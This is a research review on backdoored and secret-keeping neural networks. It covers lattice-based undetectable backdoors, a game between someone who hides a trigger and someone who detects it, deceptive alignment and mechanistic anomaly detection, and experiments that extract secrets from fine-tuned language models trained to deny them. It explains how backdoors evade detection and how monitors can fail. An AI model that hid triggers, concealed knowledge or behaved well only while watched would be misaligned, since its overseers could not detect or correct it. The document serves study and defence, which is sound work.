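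Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 does not threaten this argument. According to CIRG, it exploits the extra algebraic structure of one family of lattices, and Anthropic reported no better attack on the unstructured lattices the proof relies on. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the results of three other papers Anthropic published with it support the security of lattice-based encryption. If somebody did solve the underlying lattice problems, outsiders might find colliding pairs as easily as the trainer, but they still couldn't tell whether the trainer had planted one.

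### How small the trace is

The total variation distance is the largest difference that any test, even with unlimited computation, can achieve between the share of backdoored networks it flags and the share of honest networks it flags. At a distance of 0.03, a tester who is equally likely to receive either kind guesses correctly at most 51.5% of the time. The bound covers the whole network because the trainer changes only how the first layer is drawn and follows the honest procedure for everything else.

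The backdoored procedure produces each first layer with a probability proportional to its probability under the honest procedure times the number of sign choices that nearly balance it. If that number were the same for every first layer, the distance between the two procedures would be zero. The central part of the proof shows that the number varies only slightly, so the distance is at most of order √((m/n) log(n/m)), apart from a term that shrinks exponentially as m grows.

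A simple test shows that this bound is nearly tight. The tester adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights. In an honest network, the total averages mn. In a backdoored one, it averages about m less, because each of the m lists of weights has almost no component in the direction of z. With 10,000 inputs and 100 sums, the average is about 999,900 instead of 1,000,000, but chance moves the total by about 1,400 either way, so a tester who uses this total is right about 51.4% of the time.

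Cryptographers would not call that advantage negligible, since √(m/n) never falls below 1/√n. To make the trace ten times smaller, the trainer needs a hundred times as many inputs for each first-layer sum. A non-negligible advantage matters when one company supplies many networks. If the company backdoored a thousand networks of the size in the example, their average total would be more than two standard deviations too low, and a tester might well notice. An efficient tester would gain almost no advantage from even a thousand networks with the Fourier-feature backdoor, provided the lattice assumption holds.

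An observer with unlimited computation could still find colliding pairs by trying all 2ⁿ sign choices. These pairs would be about as close as the trainer's, in both honest and backdoored networks. The observer could therefore do everything the trainer can do with the backdoor, but would still have almost no idea whether the trainer had one.

### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 small grey images of clothing in ten categories. Their network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar items, and its first layer computes 256 sums of 784 pixels. A linear classifier using the embeddings labelled about 89% of the test images correctly, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models. The researchers added a scaled-up z to increase the backdoor's effect on the images. They also had to make the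 images greyer to keep every pixel within its permitted range, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, an ankle boot's embedding was much closer to that of its altered version than to that of another ankle boot.

At this size the theorem guarantees very little. √(256/784) is about 0.57, which would allow a test that is right nearly four times out of five, even before the constants and logarithms. 2^(n/m) is only about 8, and the strength bound divides it by 448. Bogdanov and colleagues could bring the altered images' embeddings orders of magnitude closer than those of other images in the same category, depending on how much statistical undetectability they gave up. They leave the exact total variation distance open and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

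They also tested how hard it is to find collisions without z, using four known methods on a first layer alone. With 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 sums, adding the planted z changed the layer's output by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best results from three of the methods were 0.03, 0.09 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger.

The fourth method was LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors. LLL recovers z if the balance is too perfect, so the trainer can't make the backdoor arbitrarily strong. In tests with up to 50 inputs, LLL failed as long as the balance wasn't too extreme. Beyond that size, the researchers expect rounding errors to make it fail. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because an attacker could calculate with more digits or use BKZ, a stronger relative of LLL. The weights also passed a standard check for a normal distribution, but that check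 measures only how lopsided or heavy-tailed the numbers are, and planting z has little effect on either.

The theorem's statistical guarantee doesn't cover the z planted in these tests. An honest layer with 100 inputs and 10 sums almost never has a sign choice that balances it to ten decimal places, so a search with unlimited computation would expose the backdoor, as it would for Kızıldağ's lists. Bogdanov and colleagues think it's plausible that no efficient test would expose it, but they haven't proved this.

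### Secrets that nobody planted

If the lattice assumption holds, honestly trained networks of this type also contain colliding pairs that nobody planted or knows and that no efficient algorithm can find.

Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, examined the same situation for hash functions. A hash function has more possible inputs than outputs, so at least two inputs must share an output, which is called a collision. A short, fast program that prints a collision therefore always exists, even if nobody can write it. Nobody could for SHA-1, a widely used hash function, until 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published a collision. People who called SHA-1 collision-resistant before then meant that nobody knew such a program, since one already existed. It is hard to express what nobody knows in mathematical terms.

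Rogaway states each theorem as an explicit conversion, so that anyone who knows how to break a system built on the hash function can turn that method into a collision. The subtraction step in the proof of Bogdanov and colleagues is a conversion of this kind. Their theorem also averages over random first layers, which rules out a program with one network's answer written into it. Rogaway found such averaging artificial for SHA-1, because apparently nobody had drawn SHA-1 at random from a family of functions, whereas somebody did draw the weights of the network's first layer at random. But a customer with one finished network faces Rogaway's problem again, because a program that prints a colliding pair for that network exists, and what matters is whether anybody has it.

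Dual EC, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006, is a similar case. Its specification includes two constants, P and Q, both points on an elliptic curve. There is always a number e such that multiplying Q by e in the curve's arithmetic gives P. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, showed that anyone who knows e can predict the generator's future output. They replaced Q with a point for which they had chosen e, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to work out the generator's internal state.

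Whether anybody knows e for the official Q depends on how its designers chose Q. They could have picked a secret number and computed Q from it, or picked Q directly and learned nothing about e. If they chose at random, Q has exactly the same distribution either way, so nobody could tell from Q which they did, even with unlimited computation. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse NIST of planting a backdoor. *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, an essay from the same period, considers whether the US National Security Agency, one of its employees or somebody at NIST might have the secret numbers, and adds, "Maybe nobody does." NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden revived the suspicion.

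As with the Fourier-feature backdoor, customers can protect themselves by supplying the random numbers. Training never changes the first layer, so they can check that its weights come back unaltered.

### Does the network know its colliding pairs?

An honest trainer and a dishonest one could deliver networks with exactly the same weights, because any first layer the dishonest trainer draws could also have come from the honest procedure. A definition of knowledge that depends only on the network must therefore give the same result for both. The difference has to lie in the trainers, since only the dishonest one has z.

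Under the containment definition, both networks know all their colliding pairs, since the weights determine the pairs. Under the search-cost definition, the answer depends on who is looking. The dishonest trainer needs no search, but the search is infeasible for everyone else, including the honest trainer who made the other network.

Description cost gives no reason to say that either network knows its colliding pairs. Writing down z takes only n bits, or 784 for the clothing network, and a program containing z can find a partner for any input. But that program, like the one that signs loan applications, works just as well without the network.

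Neither network knows z under use-based definitions either. The signature network from 2022 computes whether an input is a trigger, but in these two networks every input x has a partner x + z. Nothing in the computation represents z or varies with it. The near-perfect balance explains why x and x + z get almost the same output, but in Budding's terms, the networks conform to a rule without being guided by it. The balance also doesn't help the honest network reduce its loss, so it fails that criterion of Christiano and colleagues.

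*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether something inside a language model represents a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. The criteria can't be applied to these networks because no part of either network represents the claim that two inputs collide.

This verdict seems right. If an honest network knew its colliding pairs, then a list of 200 random numbers would know how to balance itself, and every random object would know the answer to every hard problem about it. The trainer put z in the backdoored network on purpose, but that is a fact about the network's history and not a reason to say that the network knows z. If the trainer erased z after drawing the weights, nobody would know it any longer, although the network would be unchanged.

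A customer who worries about backdoors wants to know what the trainer knows, and the cryptographers' definition of knowledge can be applied to a trainer. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that trainers could use their construction to prove that a network is theirs. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can then check that the network gives nearly the same output on z as on an input of all zeros. Under the lattice assumption, an impostor could not efficiently find a z that passes. Once z is public, anyone can repeat the demonstration, so a trainer who wants to prove ownership more than once would give a zero-knowledge proof instead of revealing z.

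A trainer who can reliably complete a suitable proof of knowledge knows z by Bellare and Goldreich's definition, but the definition doesn't determine whether a trainer who declines to take part knows it. The customer would then have to find out how the trainer sampled the first layer, since the weights themselves give almost no indication of this.

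## A game between someone who hides a trigger and someone who looks for it

A customer who can't tell from a network's weights whether it has a backdoor could often protect themselves by recognising a trigger when it arrives and ignoring the network's answer. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this task into a game between an attacker and a defender. Two of the paper's four authors had also written the 2021 report about the vault and the diamond.

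The players agree in advance on a class of allowed functions, such as all networks with a given architecture. Each function takes a string of n bits and answers 0 or 1. The attacker knows the defender's method. The game then has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x*, by a random draw from D.
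3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function, run it and draw more inputs from D, and must then say which pair it is.

Random guessing wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

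### Why chance picks the trigger

Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score from 1 to 1,000,000, and all scores are equally common. The allowed functions approve every score at or above some threshold, with at most one exception. The attacker starts with a function that approves scores from 600,000 up, without exception. A random draw gives 250,000, and the attacker makes that score an exception, so that f* approves it. A defender who receives f* and the score 250,000 has good reason to be suspicious, because a random score would match the exception only once in a million games.

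Suppose the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f. They could put the exception at 250,000 in the original function and move it to some other random score in f*. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender would see a function with one exception and a score that isn't the exception. Because the two cases look exactly alike, even a defender with unlimited computation could do no better than guess. The attacker would in effect have removed a backdoor instead of adding one. Christiano and colleagues use a similar example to show that defence depends on the order of the steps. If the attacker could pick the trigger, the original and the altered copy would be indistinguishable.

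### The defender with unlimited computation

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the allowed functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The lender's class has VC dimension 3, because its functions can produce all eight patterns of approval and rejection on three scores but not all sixteen on four. Approving the lowest and third-lowest of four scores while rejecting the other two would take two exceptions.

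Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computation can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where d is the VC dimension, and that no method can guarantee more than the larger of 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 and one half. So defence works when ε is small compared with 1/d. For a neural network, d is very roughly the number of weights. If d is a billion, the theorem guarantees a 99% success rate only when the attacker may change fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion.

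The defender ignores the function's output on the suspicious input and uses its outputs on other inputs to infer what the original function would have returned. Suppose the lender's defender receives the score 250,000 and a function that approves it. They run the function on 10,000 random scores and estimate the threshold as the midpoint between the highest score it rejects and the lowest it approves. The estimate is close to 600,000, so the original function probably rejected 250,000. Since the function they received approves that score, the defender flags the input.

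This procedure can fail in two ways. In about 1% of games, the 10,000 scores include the trigger itself, which distorts the estimate. In about one in 20,000 games, the suspicious score lies between the estimated threshold and the true one, so the prediction is wrong. Drawing only 100 scores would reduce the first error to one in 10,000 games but raise the second to one in 200. The defender can avoid this trade-off by repeating the procedure a hundred times with fresh scores and taking the majority answer, because the trigger almost never appears in more than half of the rounds.

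The general proof has the same structure but replaces the threshold estimate with a method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. This method works for every class and predicts the answer to a new input from m − 1 examples with an error rate of at most d/m. The defender sets m to about 1/(5ε) so that at most one round in five includes an altered answer, and the vote corrects for those rounds.

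The limit on the defender follows from an attack that uses a set of d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker picks a pattern at random and flips the answer at the trigger. The result is also a random pattern, so the defender learns nothing from it. The attacker can do this for the whole set only if ε is at least about 1/d, so a smaller ε helps the defender.

### The defender with limited computation

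The Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if some polynomial-time method reaches any desired confidence 1 − δ, provided ε is below a certain polynomial in 1/n and δ. A class is efficiently learnable, in the sense Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, if an efficient algorithm can turn random examples of any function in the class into a program that is very probably right on nearly all inputs. Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm in each round of the vote.

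The converse is false, because the defender can win on functions that nobody can learn efficiently. Suppose the answers of 2ⁿ functions come from a huge random table. Knowing a function's answers on some inputs doesn't help predict the others, so it can't be learned efficiently. But any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by never raising the alarm. This defence is trivial, so Christiano and colleagues also allow each function one exception, as with the lender. The attacker can then always find a close enough f*, and the defender checks whether the input is the exception written into the function's description. The table is still too large for any real program to store, but they conjecture that a pseudorandom function, which computes random-looking answers from a short key, could replace it.

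An efficient defender loses if the class contains all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that can carry out any efficient computation. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the same two assumptions used against the knowledge extractors. The attacker picks a key K, and f is an obfuscated program that uses K to compute a pseudorandom function. After x* is drawn at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" version of the key, which gives the right answers everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about the answer there. The altered function f* is an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and, stored separately, the wrong answer for x*.

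The defender can't tell f from f* because both are indistinguishable from a third program, which has the punctured key and the correct answer for x* written in. The third program behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the answer written in for x*, and a defender without the full key can't tell which answer is correct. A defender who could tell f from f* would therefore have broken either the obfuscation or the pseudorandom function.

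The two functions differ on a single input out of 2ⁿ, which strongly favours the unlimited defender. Suppose inputs have 100 bits and a circuit takes a million bits to write down, so the VC dimension is at most a million. The unlimited defender then loses at most about once in 10²³ games. The efficient defender does only negligibly better than a coin flip as n grows. A third observer, who has K, can run the pseudorandom function once on the given input and compare the answers.

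All three observers have the same function and the same input, and can read every gate. Whether they can tell that the input is the trigger depends only on their computing power and whether they have the key. Given the two cryptographic assumptions, this dependence on the observer is a theorem. The encrypted table showed a similar gap between observers, but there the network never used the hidden facts. Here, the program that the attacker obfuscates does use the trigger, because it compares every input with x* and answers accordingly.

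However, we can infer little from this result about functions that an efficient algorithm could learn. The original function in the proof has no practical use, and nobody can predict its answers from examples. If an efficient algorithm can learn the original function, the defender can run the voting method on f* without reading its code, so obfuscation does not protect the attacker. This again assumes that the trigger was chosen at random.

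### A defence that looks at the mechanism

Defending a decision tree takes much less computation. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branches left or right depending on its value, and outputs an answer when it reaches an end point, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k checks receives one input in 2ᵏ. The defender raises the alarm if the given input reaches a leaf that is too deep.

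Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the attacker can change the output on at most one input in ten billion, and the defender flags any input that goes 17 or more questions deep. Each leaf at that depth or deeper receives at most one input in 131,072, so together these leaves receive under 1% of inputs, and false alarms are rare. For the same reason, the trigger almost certainly goes at most 16 questions deep in the original tree. If it does, and it goes b questions deep in the altered tree, then at least one input in 2^(16+b) follows the trigger's path in both trees, and the trees disagree on all of those inputs. To stay within the attacker's limit, b must be at least 18, which is above the threshold of 17, so the defender catches the trigger.

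The whole test takes one run of the tree, whereas learning a tree takes many examples. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples alone, although efficient methods exist for a learner who can choose the inputs. They call a defence "mechanistic" if it uses how a function computes its answer, as the depth test does.

Such defences are hard to extend. A defence for formulas made of logic gates could look for gates that receive an unusual combination of signals on the suspicious input. This would miss the backdoor in a formula found by Thomas Read, which is triggered by a single input, because every gate in the formula receives every combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that switches on for the trigger and almost no other input. A mechanistic defence may therefore have to restructure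 the computation before inspecting it, which obfuscation is designed to prevent.

### Models that behave well only in training

The game is meant to be a simplified version of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. In the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion to the paper, D is the training data, f is a model that cooperates everywhere, f* is the deceptive model, and x* is an input that convinces the deceptive model that training is over. Judging one input at a time suits this case because developers can monitor a model while it runs.

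The theorem for unlimited defenders looks encouraging at first. Training would correct f* if it misbehaved on a sizeable share of the training data, so deception can survive only if ε is very small. With about as many training examples as weights, ε would have to be below roughly 1/d, where defence becomes possible.

The Alignment Research Center doubts that the voting method would work on a deceptive model. The method works because the trigger was chosen at random, so fresh examples very probably miss it. A deceptive model would instead decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Each round of the vote also amounts to retraining a model from scratch, which could produce deception again for the same reasons as the first time. The retrained models therefore may not show what an honest model would have done. I think this objection rules out using the theorem as a practical safeguard,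 but it doesn't rule out mechanistic defences.

Mechanistic defences do better in this respect, because a monitor that could detect a model reasoning that training is over would not depend on finding a random trigger.

### Detecting abnormal reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection would extend this idea to neural networks. Christiano (2022) proposed the plan in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge). Researchers would first find an explanation, in terms of the weights, of the model's behaviour in training, such as why it predicts footage of a diamond sitting in its vault. When a new input arrives, they would look for a part of that explanation that still accounts for nearly all the training behaviour but not for the behaviour on the new input. If they find one, they would flag the input.

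Suppose a model computes on every input whether to tell the truth or betray its overseers, and in training the result is always to tell the truth. An explanation of its training behaviour can treat that result as a constant. If the result later changes to lying, the constant no longer accounts for the model's behaviour, and the monitor raises the alarm.

In the comments on the post, Ramana Kumar objected that an explanation might cover both the safe cases and the unsafe one. The model's notion of an object staying put could differ subtly from ours, and a thief could exploit the difference without any change in how the model computes its prediction. Christiano replied that he could not construct a concrete case and suspected none exists, but that settling the question would require a clearer notion of explanation.

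The plan also needs a way to tell two mechanisms apart when they give the same output. For example, a simple test for primes checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every x, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, by a kind of coincidence. A small change to the test separates such numbers from primes. Christiano knew of no case in which two mechanisms were clearly distinct but no efficient test could separate them.

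Christiano also considered an obfuscated circuit that outputs 1 if either A or B is true. An efficient test exists, because a program containing the obfuscation's secret can recover A and B and check each one, but finding that program from the circuit alone is hard. He didn't count this as a counterexample, since he had asked only whether a test exists. In the terms used for the encrypted table, the description cost is low but the search cost is prohibitively high, and a monitor has to do the search.

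According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's 2026 account, nobody has yet turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

### Does training obfuscate?

One objection to the circuit theorem is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, is not an obfuscator. The Alignment Research Center agrees that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a punctured pseudorandom function, but replies that trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still can't read most of what goes on inside them. Their inability to do so shows only that today's methods fail. The theorem rules out every efficient method, and nobody has shown anything like that for networks produced by ordinary training.

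*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives the objection a formal basis in one setting. An attacker adds examples to the training data and labels each one according to a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If training on those examples produces a model that follows the rule, then training is an efficient way to learn the rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a program that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's model does. So an attacker can't use this method to train a model to follow a rule that nobody can learn efficiently.

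Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two secret rules of the same form. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together. When recovering the secret meant solving a lattice problem believed to be hard, both rates stayed at chance.

The proof covers only secrets that enter through the labels. The Fourier-feature backdoor enters through the random numbers used in training, and other attackers write their backdoors directly into the weights. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, which the overseers of a deceptive model would lack. The program the defender obtains is another trained network, which may be as hard to read as the first. Kaneko's result therefore counts against one route to cryptographic hiding, but it doesn't show that a monitor could recognise a model's first act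 of deception.

Another reply is to give the defender more information, since finished weights may be unreadable. In the circuit construction, anyone with the original key can spot the trigger at once. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a record of the training process could play a similar role for a deceptive model. Its researchers now plan to record each structure as it forms in the weights during training, because one of them considers analyzing adversarially obfuscated weights hopeless in the worst case. No one has proved that a training record would work like a key.

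### Must a surprising behaviour have an explanation?

These plans assume that an explanation exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a "no-coincidence principle", under which any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

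The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output with that ending. For n = 10, we would expect about 1,024 inputs to do so, and the chance that none would is around one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have the property for a simple reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

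The conjecture is that some efficient checker, given a circuit and a string of advice, can verify such reasons. For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length must make the checker accept, and for 99% of random circuits, no advice may make it accept. If 99% became 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

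Obfuscation doesn't obviously refute the conjecture. If someone obfuscated a circuit that had a plain reason for the property, the advice could consist of the original circuit, that reason and the random numbers the obfuscator used. The checker would rerun the obfuscator and confirm that it produces the same obfuscated circuit. The conjecture therefore says only that short advice exists, not that someone who has only the obfuscated circuit can find it.

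The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, also from 2025, addresses how much computation the search takes. It covers how to estimate a network's average behaviour from its structure instead of from test runs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. It would take about 10¹⁸ test runs to see the catastrophe once, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply them. The center's researchers conjecture that a suitable explanation always allows estimates at least as accurate as those from test runs, for the same amount of computation.

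In the version they call "train and explain", every training procedure has a matching procedure that builds the explanation in about the same time. The explaining procedure receives all the random choices made in training. If those choices include the key of an obfuscated function, it receives the key too, so the circuit theorem is not a counterexample. But the conjecture isn't fully formal, because the researchers haven't exactly defined an estimate based on structure. According to the 2026 account, they also don't fully understand any non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate. Even if the conjecture is true, it helps only those who can observe the training. A customer who receives only the finished weights is still in the same position as the efficient defender without the key.

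## Language models trained to keep a secret

Nobody has shown that ordinary training hides facts as well as an obfuscated circuit can. To test how well trained models hide facts, researchers can teach a language model a secret, train it to deny having one, and then try to extract the secret. Because they chose the secret, they can tell whether an attempt succeeded.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of secret-keeping model by fine-tuning openly available models (training them further on a smaller, specialised set of examples).

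- The secret-word model plays a guessing game. It gives hints about one word, such as "gold", but never says the word. The word appears nowhere in its 300 training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints.
- The hidden-instruction model receives an ordinary question together with a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing text in other characters. The instruction might be to answer in the style of a telegram. The model follows it but won't reveal it.
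- The user-gender model answers as though every user were a woman or, in a second version, a man. Asked how much iron the user needs, the female version recommends 18 milligrams a day and the male version 8. Both deny knowing the user's gender.

Each training set also includes examples of the model refusing to disclose its secret.

The word "knowledge" applies only loosely to the gender case. The female version has a built-in assumption that every user is female, which is false when a man talks to it. Cywiński and colleagues offer this model as an example of a system that has learned something unintended about where people use it.

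### Checking that the models have their secrets

Before trying to extract the secrets, the researchers gave each model a task it could do well only by using its secret. They asked the secret-word model to think of any word and hint at it, and another language model judged how clearly the hint pointed to the trained word. They gave the hidden-instruction model 20 encoded instructions it had not seen in training. They asked the user-gender model 400 two-choice questions, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. All three did far better than the original models they were trained from, and about as well as the original models did when given the secret in plain words.

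This is a use-based test, and its result doesn't depend on any elicitor. The test would still show that the models have their secrets even if every attempt at extraction had failed. But it doesn't meet the full use-based criteria, because a test of behaviour doesn't identify which feature of the computation is responsible for the success. The researchers also needed the secret to score the answers, so an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't run the same test.

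### The same weights, different verdicts

In each extraction trial, a small language model called the auditor received the secret-keeping model's reply and the output of one elicitation method, and guessed the secret. The auditor was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction. For instructions, the score measures how close the best guess came to the true one. The table shows the average results when the user asked for the secret directly. Each row compares elicitation methods on the same model weights.

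| Model | Reply alone (black-box) | Completing a started reply (black-box) | Writing the user's message (black-box) | Intermediate word predictions (white-box) | Words closest to the internal state (white-box) | Described features (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 1% | 4% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Hidden instruction | 13% | 96% | 97% | 21% | 52% | 26% |
| User's gender | 50% | 95% | 98% | 66% | 58% | 87% |

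For the second and third columns, the researchers wrote the beginning of a message, either the model's or the user's, and let the model finish it. For the last column, they used a tool that breaks an internal state into features, each with a short written description.

Suppose a cost-based definition allows one attempt and an error rate of 10%. The user-gender model then knows its secret relative to an elicitor who can write the start of its reply, but not relative to one who can only ask questions, because that elicitor does no better than chance. Both have black-box access, so specifying that access isn't enough to determine whether the model knows its secret. Many services let customers ask questions but not write part of the answer.

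The white-box methods did worse than the best black-box methods in every row of the table, although white-box access is the stronger kind. Anyone who holds the weights can also run the model and write the start of its reply, so the low figures describe these methods, not the best that someone with the weights could do. Each of the three white-box methods beat the other two on exactly one kind of secret.

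The figures for the hidden instruction also depend on the auditor's limits. Base64 has no key, so anyone who recognises it can decode it in a moment. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that can't decode Base64, because a more capable one could have read the instruction straight from the input.

The auditor did better than in the table when the user asked for a hint instead of the word. It then guessed the secret word correctly 42% of the time from the reply alone, and about 85% of the time with the best white-box readings. With the same readings taken from the original model, before fine-tuning, its success fell to 30% or less, so the useful signal came from what fine-tuning had added. The researchers explain the gap between hints and direct questions by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without using the word. A reader may then fail because there is nothing to read at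 that moment. The use-based criteria in the 2021 report also apply to one input at a time, so by those criteria a model may know its word when it gives a hint but not when it refuses.

### More attempts and better readers

An earlier version of the word game shows how much a larger budget helps. For *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 models, each with its own word from a list of 1,000 common nouns. They gave each method ten attempts per model and counted it as successful if at least one attempt found the word. Plain questions never found the word, and trick questions found it for 17.5% of the models. Having the model complete a reply begun for it worked for 15%, or for 70% after three rounds of the game. Another language model that guessed from the hints found the word for 95%. The best white-box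 method found it for 35% when it named one candidate per attempt and for 75% when it named five.

These models don't confirm a correct guess, so extra attempts help less. If the elicitor takes its most frequent guess as its answer, success falls from 17.5% to zero for trick questions, and from 75% to 20% for the white-box method with five candidates.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) later trained a copy of a language model to answer plain-English questions about another model's internal states. For the model used in the word game, this took about a million examples and 12 hours on one processor, and none of the examples came from a model with a secret. When users asked for the secret directly, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. This comparison is rough because the first figure covers 20 words and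 the second covers three. For the hidden instruction, the oracle reached 59%, compared with 52%. The oracle also gives an answer even when it lacks good grounds for one.

A reader of this kind may not need special training. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) recorded 26 million internal states while a model processed about 3,900 ordinary documents. An AI agent reads a new state by looking up the most similar recorded ones and checking what text produced them. With requests for hints, and with related words counted as correct, this method found the secret word in 73% of attempts, compared with 80% for the oracle and 51% for the method based on described features. The lookup method did best at identifying the user's gender, with 94% against the oracle's 91%.

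The verdict can also depend on the reader's training. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, made new secret-word models and compared how well three kinds of oracle read them. Oracles trained on the original model named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret word and only 35% for oracles trained on models with the same secret word. Given a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model favoured "moon", and one trained on a "moon" model favoured "leaf".

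A simple classifier could still find the word, well above chance, in the internal states of the oracles that failed to name it. Like the model it is supposed to read, this kind of oracle holds the word but leaves it out of its answers. An auditor who relied on such an oracle would need another elicitor to get the word from it.

### Why a secret in use leaves traces

The network with the encrypted table never uses its ciphertext, and models that respond only to a trigger use their secret only when the trigger appears. But a model that gives hints about the word "gold" has to let the word influence what it writes, which is why another model could guess the word from the hints. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its input, its harmless outputs still carry some information about the secret.

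The influence also passes through the internal states, in a form that readers can often interpret. I think this is mainly because the model could already represent "gold" before anyone chose it as a secret. Fine-tuning appears to reuse that representation, which anyone with the original model can study in advance. This would explain how Karvonen and colleagues could read secret-keeping models with an oracle that had never been trained on one. A cipher's owner, by contrast, picks a new random key that nobody can study beforehand.

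The secrets are also small. A word from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits and a gender carries one bit, compared with 128 bits for a typical cryptographic key. An elicitor can check every noun on the list against the hints.

Training a model to avoid a word can leave a trace of that word. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's word predictions before and after fine-tuning. For a model whose secret was "smile", training had suppressed the word itself, but the words that stood out in the comparison included "photographers" and "selfies".

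*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a small-scale example of the gap between description cost and search cost. Its method sorts internal states into regions and lists the words associated with each. The paper reports results for 21 secret-word models. When the researchers used the secret to pick the region, the word was among that region's top four in 17 models. A fixed rule that looks at only two regions, chosen without the secret, succeeded in 13. For the other four, a short pointer to the right region would be enough, but an elicitor without it must search further.

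In these models, using a secret leaves readable traces, but an obfuscated program can use a secret without leaving any. No one has proved that the secrets in these models are hard to find, and extracting them would not require solving a lattice problem or inverting a one-way function.

### What failed attempts show

A successful extraction sets an upper limit on the cost of getting a fact out of a model, but a failed one sets no lower limit, because an untried method might still work. In the October 2025 table, direct questions had little success at extracting the secret word. The same paper reports notably better results when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, and the oracle appeared two months later. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) reports extracting a secret from 296 of the 363 models in a catalogue. It likewise calls each failure one-way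 evidence, which doesn't show that the model is robust.

Stronger models may also keep secrets better. The models trained to keep secrets had 8 to 70 billion weights, and their base models are now far behind the best. *Seamless Deception* (2026) finds that larger language models conceal knowledge better, and that auditors with only black-box access can't reliably detect the concealment.

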